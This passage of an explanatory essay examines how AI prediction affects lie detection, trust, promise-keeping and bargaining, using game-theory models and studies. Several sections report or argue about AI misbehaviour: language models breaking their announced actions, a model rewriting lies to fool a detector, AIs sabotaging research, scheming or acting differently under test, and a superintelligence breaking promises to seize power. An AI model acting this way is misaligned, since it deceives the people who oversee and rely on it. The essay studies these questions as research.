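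People rely on a detector more if they see its prediction before forming their own view. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed viewers an algorithm's flags for contestants who were very likely to steal or to split. Viewers who saw the flags before watching the contestants' conversation made significantly more accurate predictions. Flags shown afterwards influenced predictions less and had no significant effect on accuracy. Viewers who had already formed an opinion were more confident that they could do as well as the algorithm.

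These findings complicate the usual legal safeguard of having a person check the machine. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes polygraphs and similar AI tools as high-risk when police, migration or border authorities use them. It allows these tools but requires human oversight, and in the experiment with the made-up AI, human judgment made an accurate detector worse. The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This would probably stop an employer from using an algorithm like the one for *Golden Balls*, which relies partly on emotions in people's faces. A detector that analyses only text might fall outside the ban.

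### Do people lie less when a machine might catch them?

People may become more honest if they believe that a machine can read them, even when it can't. A polygraph trade site's entry on the *bogus pipeline* credits Jones and Sigall with first documenting this in 1971. They attached people to a device that supposedly measured their true attitudes, and people spoke more candidly about themselves.

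A more recent experiment suggests that fear of detection may not be the main reason. Researchers at an Israeli university showed 99 students dots on a screen and paid them ten times as much for reporting more dots on the right as for reporting more on the left, whether or not the report was true. Some of the students then took a mock polygraph test and received a random verdict. In the next round, net cheating fell by about 9 percentage points among those told that they had cheated and by about 7 among those told that they hadn't, but it didn't fall among students who did a maths task instead. Cheats who were told they hadn't cheated had just learned that the machine could be wrong, so they had little reason to fear it. The researchers think the verdicts reminded students of their moral standards. In a second experiment, a polygraph test without a verdict didn't reduce cheating.

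Many people already behave as if others could detect their lies. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) had people record true and false video messages about news events. The senders wrongly expected their true messages to be more believable. Most told the truth when their task was to persuade, even though they had an incentive to lie, but most lied when they didn't have to persuade anyone. A weak AI detector could undermine this honesty if it showed people how many of their lies went unnoticed.

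The experiments with AI detectors don't establish whether the detectors deter lying. Von Schenk and colleagues told people when to lie, and the *Golden Balls* contestants made their choices years before anyone ran the algorithm on them. *Experimental economics for machine learning* describes a detector trained on people recorded while lying in an experiment. It was 67 percent accurate, but that figure doesn't measure whether it discourages lying. To measure deterrence, researchers could pay people according to their own report of a die roll, and tell some of them that an AI of known accuracy will check the report. They could then see whether lying falls as the stated accuracy rises.

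### How better detection can lead to more lies

In theory, lie detection could increase lying. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) models a sender who wants a receiver to take some action, such as buying a car, whatever the facts. The receiver wants to buy only good cars. The sender commits in advance to how often she will lie, and the receiver knows this policy. A detector catches each lie with probability q and never flags a true claim.

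Suppose a dealer has 100 good cars and 200 bad ones, and customers buy a car if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. Without a lie detector, her best policy is to call all the good cars and half of the bad ones good. Customers then buy all 200 cars she calls good, because half of them are. If she called any more of the bad cars good, customers would stop buying.

A detector makes the claims that it doesn't flag more credible, and this lets the dealer lie more.

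| Chance of catching a lie | Bad cars called good | Lies caught | Bad cars sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 133 | 33 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Lying doubles as detection improves from 0 to 50 percent, but customers still buy 100 good cars and 100 bad ones, so neither side is better or worse off. At 50 percent, the dealer is already lying about every bad car and can't compensate any further. If μ is the share of good cars and t is the probability of a good car that customers require, this threshold is

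1 − μ(1 − t)/(t(1 − μ)).

Above that level, detection starts to help customers, though the dealer behaves more strangely. At 75 percent, she calls about 53 of the good cars bad. If the detector catches the lie, the customer learns that the car is good and buys it. If it detects no lie, a car called bad is still as likely to be good as bad, so customers buy that too. Even so, she sells only 60 bad cars instead of 100.

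The dealer lies so freely because she has nothing to lose. She can't sell a bad car by admitting it's bad, and Min and Ederer assume that she doesn't mind being caught. But the researcher without ethics approval could lose the limited access that she would get by telling the truth. A hospital that wants detection to deter lies should therefore offer something to people who admit an inconvenient truth, or penalise the lie itself.

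The result also depends on the dealer's ability to commit. Min and Ederer consider a version in which her commitment binds only some of the time. If it binds a third of the time and the detector catches just under a quarter of lies, customers don't believe an unflagged claim that a car is good. So the dealer calls her good cars bad, hoping the detector will expose the lie, and customers make the right decision about nearly 225 of the 300 cars. When detection rises to just above a quarter, her claims become credible enough for her to exploit, and customers make the right decision about only 200.

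Results can be more encouraging in models where the sender can't commit at all. In one such model, Dziuda and Salas, whose work Min and Ederer discuss, find that detection reduces lying. In *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022), the receiver can pay to check a claim, which gives senders with moderate or good news a reason to be truthful. *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* finds that lying doesn't steadily rise or fall as a detector becomes more accurate. A superhuman predictor might bring people closer to the dealer's position, since an AI that knew how often someone lies could treat her habits as a policy, even if she never announced one.

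False alarms hurt the dealer without necessarily helping her customers. If the detector catches 25 percent of lies but also flags 5 percent of true claims, she sells 190 cars instead of 200. Customers are still right about 200 of the 300 cars.

A dealer can escape the detector altogether if she is allowed to be vague. "This car may be good or bad" is never a lie, and Min and Ederer show that a dealer who can say this does as well as if there were no detector. She says it about every good car and half of the bad ones, and calls the rest bad. Similarly, *Golden Balls* contestants who made statements they could later reinterpret as true were more likely to steal, according to earlier research that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite. A detector that checks only literal truth would miss them, but one trained on what contestants went on to do could learn to treat vagueness as a sign that a contestant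 will steal.

Liars can also get help from AI. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model could rewrite false statements so that a text-based detector classified them as truthful. The researcher could similarly have a chatbot write her promise to the hospital. This might defeat a detector that reads only the promise, but it wouldn't change her record of keeping or breaking earlier promises.

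## Who can trust whom when only one side can predict?

The hospital's AI doesn't have to examine every researcher who makes it a promise. If examining people takes a lot of effort, it may sometimes take them at their word, and some of them may count on that. Newcomb's predictor forecasts everyone, but Kovařík and colleagues study what happens when the predictor decides whether a forecast is worth the effort.

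### The simulation game

In a simulation game, two players choose their actions, but one of them can first give up an amount c of its payoff to learn what the other will do, and then make its best response. The other player can't tell whether this has happened. In the original story, a customer simulates her AI assistant, but the mathematics is the same if the AI simulates the human.

Suppose an AI manages a fund and could entrust $100,000 to a human trader, who would earn a $50,000 profit with it. If she keeps their deal, they split the profit. If she cheats, she disappears with all $150,000. The AI can refuse to deal with her, or pay $7,000 for a perfect forecast of whether she will cheat.

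| | Trader keeps the deal | Trader cheats |
|---|---|---|
| AI trusts her without checking | AI +$25,000, trader +$25,000 | AI −$100,000, trader +$150,000 |
| AI checks, then decides | AI +$18,000, trader +$25,000 | AI −$7,000, trader $0 |
| AI refuses | $0 each | $0 each |

If the AI couldn't check, the trader would cheat whenever it trusted her, so the AI would refuse. Checking helps, but the AI can't check every time. If it did, she would always keep the deal, so checking would waste $7,000, but if it then stopped checking, she would cheat again.

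In the cooperative equilibrium, each side is unpredictable enough to leave the other indifferent between its options. A check costs the AI $7,000 and saves it $100,000 if the trader would have cheated, so the AI breaks even on checking when she cheats 7 percent of the time. The trader gets $25,000 for certain if she is honest and $150,000 if she cheats and the AI hasn't checked, so she breaks even on cheating when the AI skips the check one time in six. On average, the AI then gains 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 and the trader gains $25,000. The AI loses $100,000 in only about 1.2 percent of deals.

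Cheaper forecasts make the trader more honest, but the AI still checks five times in six, because that rate depends only on what she stands to gain. If a check cost $1,000, she would cheat 1 percent of the time and the AI's average gain would rise to $23,750. If a check cost more than $20,000, the AI would do better to refuse.

The equilibrium without trust also still exists. If the AI expects the trader to cheat at least 72 percent of the time, a check would reveal an honest trader too rarely to be worth making, so the AI refuses without checking. The trader then loses nothing by being dishonest. Prediction makes cooperation possible here but doesn't guarantee it.

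Kovařík and colleagues assume the forecast is always right. If the AI could check everybody for free but was sometimes wrong, the hitchhiker's formula would apply, and the trader would do better by being honest only if the AI was right more than about 86 percent of the time. The algorithm that predicted who would steal on *Golden Balls* was much less accurate than that.

### When distrust is the only obstacle

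The trader would gain if she could visibly bind herself to keep the deal, because the AI would then trust her and both would profit. Kovařík and colleagues call a game a "generalised trust game" if letting one player make such a commitment would leave both better off than any equilibrium of the original game. They prove that, apart from some cases involving ties, letting the other player simulate that player creates a new equilibrium that is also better for both, provided the simulation uses few enough resources. Being predictable therefore serves much the same purpose as a binding commitment in these games. In other kinds of games, prediction can benefit one side and harm the other, or even harm both.

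This result assumes the AI can predict exactly what the trader will do, even if she decides by tossing a coin. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its simulator learns how likely the other player is to cheat, but not whether she will cheat this time. In the paper's example, the total profit is $40,000, cheating gains the trader $100,000, and a check costs $2,000.

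Suppose the trader plans to keep the deal every time. She could decide to keep it 99 percent of the time instead, and an AI that discovered this would still trust her, since it would still expect a profit. She can continue lowering her reliability until the AI expects to break even:

p × $20,000 = (1 − p) × $100,000,

which gives p = 5/6, or about 83 percent. She doesn't have to leave the AI enough profit to cover the $2,000 check, because by the time it is deciding whether to trust her, it has already spent the money. But the AI can foresee all this. Checking would lose it $2,000, so it doesn't check. The trader then has no reason to be honest at all, and the AI refuses to deal with her.

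The 2024 paper proves that the same thing happens in any game where the simulated player sees the other side's move before choosing her own. This result covers the hitchhiker in the city, the borrower with her loan and the researcher with the hospital's records. Any of them could in principle roll dice to decide whether to keep a promise, and even a perfect understanding of them wouldn't let the AI predict the roll.

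Ordinary human inconsistency is less of a problem. If a trader forgets her obligations 3 percent of the time, the AI still makes $16,400 on average before the cost of the check. Trust breaks down only if people deliberately cheat as often as the AI will tolerate. The AI could also avoid the problem by committing to check everyone and refuse anyone less than 99 percent reliable. Both papers rule this out by assuming the AI always makes its best response to what it learns. An AI that dealt with thousands of traders might have good reason to stick to a strict rule, as a lender sticks to a published cutoff.

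Kovařík and colleagues find that simulation can still help if the AI has a safer way to trust people. Suppose it can secretly protect most of the money but makes a smaller profit if it does. Each side then gets $10,000 if the trader is honest, and she can steal only $25,000. If her reliability falls below 75/85, or about 88 percent, an AI that has checked her will choose the safer option. She earns much less when it does, so she has a reason to stay at 88 percent, where the AI makes about $5,900 before the cost of the check.

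In equilibrium, she usually picks this level of reliability but occasionally chooses a plan that is certain to cheat, and the AI either checks her or uses the safer option without checking. With these sums, I calculate average gains of about $3,400 for the AI and $17,200 for the trader. Simulation can also help players who need to both trust each other and coordinate. Unpredictability can help both sides when cooperation depends on keeping a secret, such as a password.

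### Why the trust runs one way

In all of these examples, the AI puts its money at risk and the human might cheat. In the original story, where a woman is deciding whether to give her savings to an AI assistant, the assistant might cheat. Its ability to predict her gives her no reason to trust it, because she needs a forecast of what the assistant will do.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a game between two computer programs. The first can keep $3 or send it to the second, which then receives $6. The first can safely send the money if it simulates the second and finds that the second will cooperate, but the second doesn't need to simulate the first.

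A superhuman predictor could therefore rely on people in many situations where they couldn't rely on it. It could lend to strangers, hand over records or pay for work in advance, and lose little to cheats. A person who can't predict the AI should refuse the same risks unless she has some other protection. If the AI would have kept the deal, its inability to show this costs each of them $25,000.

### Do current AI systems keep their word?

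She might look at how AI systems have behaved in the past. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six kinds of game. The researchers wrote a public announcement of what each model would do, then let the model choose its action. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. This is weak evidence about promises that a model makes itself, because the models didn't write the announcements and the researchers told them nothing that made the announcements binding.

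In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five AI agents played the same games for ten rounds, and each agent made a private plan, announced an action and then acted. When all five agents used the same model, the share of announcements they broke ranged from 0 to 98.6 percent, depending on the model and the game.

Playing repeated rounds made some models more honest. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6 percent in the second and between 12 and 28 percent after that. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 percent in every round. In another game, where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss for the group, GPT-5.2 became less honest as the rounds went on.

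A model can break an announcement without betraying anyone. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4 percent of its announcements in the restaurant game, mostly by announcing an expensive meal and then ordering a cheap one, which saved everyone money. All three models made their announcements to other AI agents, and all three now have more capable successors. Still, the results suggest that a model's record in one kind of situation is a poor guide to whether it will do what it announces in another.

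An AI can also break a promise because it has no means of keeping it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) is about replies that rely on abilities the system doesn't have, such as when a chatbot without calendar access promises a reminder. Predicting the chatbot's intentions wouldn't reveal that it can't send the reminder.

### Why a much stronger AI might break its promises

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the most extreme case in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A developer could shut down a young AI but agrees to let it become superintelligent. In return, the AI promises people a large share of the resources it will eventually control. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would break this promise.

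Yudkowsky and Soares's first reason is that the AI probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. People often keep their word even when doing so no longer benefits them. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this is because a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than an instinct to be honest only when reputation matters. Training an AI is a different process and would probably produce different shortcuts. Even if a weaker AI sincerely made the promise, the system it grew into might feel no more bound by it than an adult feels bound by a promise she made at four.

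The second reason is that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, so it would gain nothing by keeping it. This argument comes from the inventors of functional decision theory (FDT), and it is consistent with their theory. A follower of FDT pays the driver after reaching the city because the driver's forecast depended on how she decides. But if the developer can't tell which AIs would keep their promises, its decision to release this one doesn't depend on what the AI later decides, so FDT gives the AI no reason to keep its promise.

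Yudkowsky and Soares compare the developer to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so she should buy it only if it is more than 80 percent likely to work. A clever seller might be honest with mechanics and sell broken cars to everybody else. Two superintelligences might be able to verify how each other makes decisions, so they could deal with each other like the seller and a mechanic, while people would be like the other customers.

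By the hitchhiker's formula, though, a developer would need only slight predictive ability to give the AI a reason to keep its promise. If keeping the promise means giving up a tenth of what the AI gains from being released, the developer's forecasts have to be right more than 53 percent of the time. But those forecasts have to depend on how the later superintelligence would decide, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people are nowhere near able to make such forecasts. A developer that was right only 53 percent of the time would also be reckless to release any AI, because it couldn't be sure that the AI would respond to this incentive.

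### Repeated dealings, courts and inspection

Most promises have lower stakes than this one, and an AI may want to make another deal afterwards. Suppose the woman will stop dealing with her AI assistant if it ever cheats her. It can take $150,000 now, or earn $25,000 from this deal and from each one that follows. Honesty is at least as profitable if the chance of another deal after each one is at least five in six. If the assistant could steal $1.5 million, that chance would have to be more than 98 percent.

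In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) want the law to encourage such dealings. AI systems currently have no legal rights or duties, and their owners can alter or delete them at will. Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts people and capable AIs with conflicting goals in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does best by attacking the other. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Each side could then profit from many small trades, and would lose those future profits if it attacked. *Beyond Control*, a summary of their proposal, notes that a bare peace agreement would be much more fragile, partly because people might abandon it once it became a burden.

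Courts could also enforce a single deal. If a court only took back the $150,000, it would have to prove cheating in five out of six cases where the assistant cheated to make honesty pay. If it also fined the assistant $150,000, proving it in 42 percent of those cases would be enough. An AI that owned nothing couldn't pay a fine, so property rights would matter here too.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to arguments from repeated dealings that there is sometimes an obvious last round. European powers broke treaties with Native Americans once they no longer had to fear retaliation. An AI might similarly keep hundreds of contracts while it is weak and stop when it can overpower the courts. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power and accept that a strong enough system may need nothing from people. They think this point could come later than one might expect, because people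 could remain useful trading partners even for AIs that are better at everything.

Inspection is another possible protection, but only if it reveals what the AI will do when it matters. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a developer could supply fake source code or change the system after the inspection, and that a capable AI might notice it is in a simulation and behave differently.

It is often easier to inspect what the AI delivers. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* distinguishes goods that people can verify immediately from promises they can check only later. For example, an AI might show its developer where it had sabotaged earlier research, and the developer could confirm this before giving anything in return. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with AIs that secretly have goals of their own but are still too weak to take over.

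If the AI delivers first, it risks not being paid. A superhuman predictor would be well placed to judge that risk, although today's developers control so much of what their systems see that an AI may have trouble telling a real offer from a test. People would need to predict very little, because they could check what the AI delivered before paying. But this arrangement doesn't work for a promise never to seize power, because people can't verify before paying that the AI will keep it.

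## Who gains in bargaining when one side can predict the other?

The trader and the AI that manages a fund split their profit evenly because they had agreed to. If they had to negotiate the split, the AI could forecast the smallest share she would accept and offer her exactly that. Such forecasts are often a large advantage, but in some games a person who knows that an AI can predict her can use this against it, and the AI would be better off without them.

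### When one side can gain only what the other loses

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, being able to predict the other player never makes the predictor worse off. In one of their examples, two players each pick a number. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 10, and a person pays an AI $1 if their numbers match and receives $1 if they don't. Without a forecast, the AI can expect to match her one time in ten, so it loses 80 cents a round on average. With perfect forecasts, it wins $1 every round.

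A person can defend herself by choosing at random, but this protects her only if the AI can't foresee the result. In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues imagine a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors using a random number generator. Knowing that the robot plays each move a third of the time doesn't help an opponent, but an opponent who can foresee the generator's output wins every game. A die rolled after the forecast would therefore protect a person, but random numbers she makes up in her head might not.

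People tend to follow patterns even when they try to choose at random. In 1953 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a machine that guessed which of two options a player would pick next. It tracked only eight situations, such as when a player had just won twice with the same choice, and recorded what the player had done the last two times each one came up. That was enough to beat most people. Professional tennis players do better, though not perfectly. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Walker and Wooders (2001) found that top players won about as many points serving to one side as to the other, as they should if they randomise well, but switched sides too often for their serves to be random.

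If an AI bets a person $1 at even odds each round that it can guess which of two options she will choose, and it is right 60 percent of the time, she loses an average of 20 cents a round. If she chose by tossing a coin, she would break even on average.

### How the predicted side can win

Most bargaining isn't zero-sum, because both sides usually lose if they can't agree. The person may then benefit from being predictable. Kovařík and colleagues demonstrate this with what they call the commitment game. Suppose an AI chooses Up or Down and a person chooses Left or Right, with these payoffs:

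| | Person chooses Left | Person chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| AI chooses Up | AI $0, person $3 | AI $1, person $2 |
| AI chooses Down | AI $2, person $1 | AI $0, person $0 |

If neither can predict the other, the person should choose Left, which pays her $1 more whatever the AI does. The AI can work this out, so it chooses Down and gets $2, while she gets $1.

Now suppose the AI always forecasts her choice and plays its best response, and she knows this. If she is going to choose Left, it will choose Down and she will get $1. If she is going to choose Right, it will choose Up and she will get $2. So she chooses Right, and the AI's payoff falls from $2 to $1. She has become the Stackelberg leader, like the lender that publishes its cutoff before anyone applies.

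The AI can't avoid this by not making a forecast if she expects it to make one, because she will choose Right anyway, and Up is then the AI's best response. Kovařík and colleagues show that prediction can hurt the predictor even when it is free and optional. The original outcome, in which the AI gets $2, is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If she sometimes chose Right by mistake, the AI would gain by forecasting, and once it did, she would do better to choose Right on purpose.

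A small forecasting cost doesn't change much. If each forecast costs the AI 10 cents, there is an equilibrium in which it makes a forecast half the time and she chooses Left 5 percent of the time. She still averages $2, and the AI averages 95 cents.

She does even better if the AI always checks but can learn only her odds. She can then choose Left just under a third of the time. The AI's best response is still Up, so she averages about $2.33 and the AI about 67 cents. *Stackelberg Games and Cooperative Commitment* explains that a leader who can commit to odds gets at least as much as she would if both players chose at once. The person in the number-guessing game lost because the AI foresaw the actual number, not just the odds.

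### Chicken with an omniscient driver

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. *Superior Beings* (Brams 2007, first published in 1983) uses games like this to study how people might deal with a being that knows everything. A person who knows that the other driver can foresee her choice can decide not to swerve. The other driver foresees this and has to swerve to avoid a crash. Brams, a political scientist, calls this the paradox of omniscience.

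The paradox is fairly rare. There are 78 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, finds that only six of them, including Chicken, let the ordinary player get her best outcome at the omniscient player's expense, and only if she knows that the other player is omniscient. Brams thinks the paradox can be resolved if the players can keep moving in turn after their first choices. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, disagrees and argues that it can't be resolved for games in their normal form.

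Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* overstates the predictor's disadvantage, because an omniscient driver can also recognise people who are bluffing. Suppose both players get $300 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets $200 and the other gets $400. If neither swerves, both get nothing. Without prediction, there is an equilibrium in which each player goes straight a third of the time and averages about $267. An AI that could predict people would get $400 from everyone who was going to swerve and $200 from everyone who wasn't. It would average less than $267 only if more than two thirds of people were determined to go straight.

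If people behaved as they did before the AI had forecasts, the forecasts could only help it. The forecasts hurt the AI when enough people learn about them and become more stubborn.

### Splitting ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose an AI proposes how to split $10 with a person, in whole dollars. If it predicts that she will accept any positive amount, it offers her $1. If it predicts that she will refuse anything below $7, it offers $7, because keeping $3 is better than getting nothing.

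This is good for her, but prediction can be bad for people who are less stubborn. Suppose half of people would accept $1 and the other half would refuse anything below $5. An AI that couldn't tell them apart would make $4.50 on average by offering everyone $1, and $5 by offering everyone $5, so it would offer $5. An AI that could tell them apart would offer $1 to the people who would take it and $5 to the rest, and would make $7 on average. Stubborn people would still get $5, but the others would lose $4 each because the AI would no longer have to treat them as if they might refuse.

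### Why the advantage may not reach real people

To get $7, a person has to be someone who would really turn down $6. If the AI offers her $6 anyway, refusing costs her $6 and gains her nothing, so she faces the same problem as the hitchhiker who has reached the city.

The commitment game has the same difficulty if the AI moves before she does. Once it has chosen Up, Left pays her $3 and Right only $2. Causal decision theory (CDT) therefore recommends Left, and an AI that foresees this will choose Down. If the AI acts on its forecasts and their accuracy is r, being disposed to choose Right pays her 2r dollars on average, and being disposed to choose Left pays r + 3(1 − r). So being disposed to choose Right is better only if r is above three quarters.

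A person may also change how she negotiates too late to benefit. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who has a copy of an AI agent's original code and may use it to plan a blackmail attempt. The agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. If it follows CDT, it won't make itself refuse blackmail, because changing itself now can't affect what the researcher infers from the old code. Similarly, a person who becomes a tougher negotiator this year may face a model trained on last year's messages. If the model doesn't foresee the change, it will make her the same poor offers, and she will refuse them and get nothing.

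#### The AI may have a policy of its own

In the cases so far, the AI has made its best response to what it predicts. But in bargaining, as in its dealings with traders, it might do better to stick to a fixed policy.

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a version of the ultimatum game in which a person and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither gets anything. The AI can simulate the person completely. It follows updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory (FDT), so it chooses the best policy for all the situations it might face. The person knows only that the AI is a very good predictor. She writes 9, expecting the AI to foresee this and write 1, and it does.

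Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. The AI could have avoided the loss with a policy of writing 5 whatever it predicted. A person who knew this would write 5 too. The AI wouldn't have to refuse every unfair demand. If it gave in to a demand for $9 only half the time, the demand would be worth $4.50 on average, less than the $5 the person could have had by asking for an equal share. In general, the AI can make asking for more than $5 unprofitable by giving in to a demand for d dollars with a probability slightly below 5/d.

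This works only if she knows about the policy or can guess it. If she wrongly believes that the AI will give in, she will write 9, and both may well get nothing. The AI's forecasts can't prevent this, because the problem is what she believes about the AI. A company could publish the policy, but she would have to trust that it was telling the truth, and the company would gain from pretending to be inflexible, just as she would.

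#### The AI can choose whom to deal with

An AI that foresees a demand for $7 can also look for another worker. If it has only one contract to offer and someone equally good would accept $2, the worker who demands $7 gets nothing. She gains by holding out only if the AI needs her in particular or has enough contracts for everyone. A comment on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues similarly that God, if he exists, doesn't play Chicken, because he would have to lose to any opponent who won't swerve.

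A predictor can also choose its victims, like the blackmailer who threatens only people she expects to pay. Soares and Fallenstein describe a way of extracting money without a threat. A wealthy AI agent thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal will happen. She then sends the agent an honest message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay.

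An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. It therefore gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and loses about $100.2 million on average, including losses from the scandal. An agent that refuses to pay gets the message only when the scandal is real, and loses $600,000 on average, the same as it would without the researcher. Causal decision theory (CDT) also recommends refusing, since paying can't prevent the scandal.

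The victim here is a machine, but an AI could send such messages to people. It might tell a patient that either she is healthy and will pay for a treatment, or she is ill and won't pay. The message could be true and still be designed to make her pay for a treatment she doesn't need.

### Races to commit

If the side that settles its position first gets the better deal, both sides have a reason to hurry. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by the consequences they expect and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a rival who has already made a binding threat, even a malicious one. Agents that can observe each other's thoughts cannot bluff, and Kokotajlo thinks they are under constant pressure to commit early rather than think longer.

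Suppose an AI and a person get nothing unless they agree on how to split $10. The AI could predict what the person will demand, but it commits to taking at least $6 before making any forecast, because a forecast might give it a reason to settle for less. Meanwhile, the person has resolved to accept no less than $6 because she expects the AI to foresee this and give in. They end up with nothing, although both would have done better with an even split.

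*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* accepts that agents who commit before looking at each other's commitments could end up carrying out disastrous threats. It mainly disputes that time pressure forces them to commit so quickly. Waiting might work for superintelligences that could verify each other's plans, but it would help a person less, because she can't verify an AI's plans. An AI company could also choose its negotiating policy years before she became a customer, so she might never have a chance to commit first.

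Kokotajlo describes a board game in which a friend announced a commitment to make him lose if he made a certain move. Kokotajlo didn't comply. He suspects most people would consider the threat unsportsmanlike or even bullying, and giving in cowardly. A person who feels this way has some protection against an AI that makes threats, if the AI can tell she feels this way.

### When prediction stops people from bargaining at all

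Prediction can leave both sides worse off. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people who could start a business together and earn 100 each. One of them would keep her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Her partner could try to guess it, but with 456,976 possible passwords he would almost certainly fail and go to jail. If he could predict her password, he would steal the money, leaving him with 200 and her with −10. Foreseeing this, she would turn down the partnership, and neither would earn anything.

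A company could lose by being able to predict the lowest price a seller will accept. Suppose an inventor needs to spend $30,000 on a prototype that only one company can use and that is worth $100,000 to that company. If she expects to get half of the $100,000, she builds it and makes $20,000. But once she has spent the $30,000, she would accept almost any price rather than get nothing. If the company's AI negotiator can predict this, it will offer her very little. Expecting that, she won't build the prototype unless the company agrees on a price beforehand, so the company has a reason to bind its own AI.

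### What happens when AI systems negotiate

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people do better with a stronger AI negotiating for them. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got $100 to spend. Their AI agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees then exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

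Anthropic compared Opus and Haiku on 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These differences were about 12 to 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. In the mixed runs, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this gap may partly reflect differences in the items sold.

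People didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means a deal is fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

But Project Deal tested general capability rather than prediction. Opus may have asked for better prices, written more appealing listings or kept better track of rival offers. Nobody measured how well either model forecast what the other side would accept, and both sides of every negotiation were AI systems. To isolate prediction, researchers could use the same model for everyone and give some agents an accurate forecast of the other side's lowest acceptable price. They could then tell some of the people on the other side about the forecast and see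 whether those people held out for a higher price.

Some employees told their agents to negotiate hard, but this didn't help much either. It had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or on the prices they paid. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. These results don't refute the argument that a stubborn person benefits from being predicted, because an agent with aggressive instructions may still accept a poor offer, and the agents on the other side had no forecast of whether it would.

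Meta's Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, comes closer to a test of prediction against people. Players negotiate privately and then reveal their moves at the same time, so it helps to know who will keep their word. Cicero forecast the other players' moves from the board and from what they had said to it. Meta's researchers reported in 2022 that over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average. But Cicero also planned well and wrote persuasive messages, so the result doesn't measure how much its forecasts contributed. It played anonymously, so its opponents had little chance to exploit being predicted by a machine.

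### Personalised prices

Shops already use forecasts of what people will pay. A personalised price is like an offer in the ultimatum game, because the seller names it and the customer takes it or leaves it. Suppose an app costs nothing to copy and is worth $100 to half of its customers and $60 to the rest. If the seller must set a single price, it earns most by charging $60, which everyone pays. The customers who value the app at $100 are then $40 better off. If the seller can predict what the app is worth to each customer, it can charge those customers $100 and take that $40.

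Prediction can also help customers who would otherwise go without. If the app were worth only $40 to the second group, the seller's best single price would be $100, and that group wouldn't buy it. With personalised prices, the seller would offer it to them for slightly less than $40. They would gain a little, the first group would lose nothing, and the seller would gain most.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Dubé and Misra studied a recruitment website that sold its service to businesses. After testing randomly chosen prices, they trained a model to set a price for each customer. They estimated that personalised prices would raise profits by 19 percent compared with the best single price. Customers as a group would be worse off, but more than 60 percent of them would pay less.

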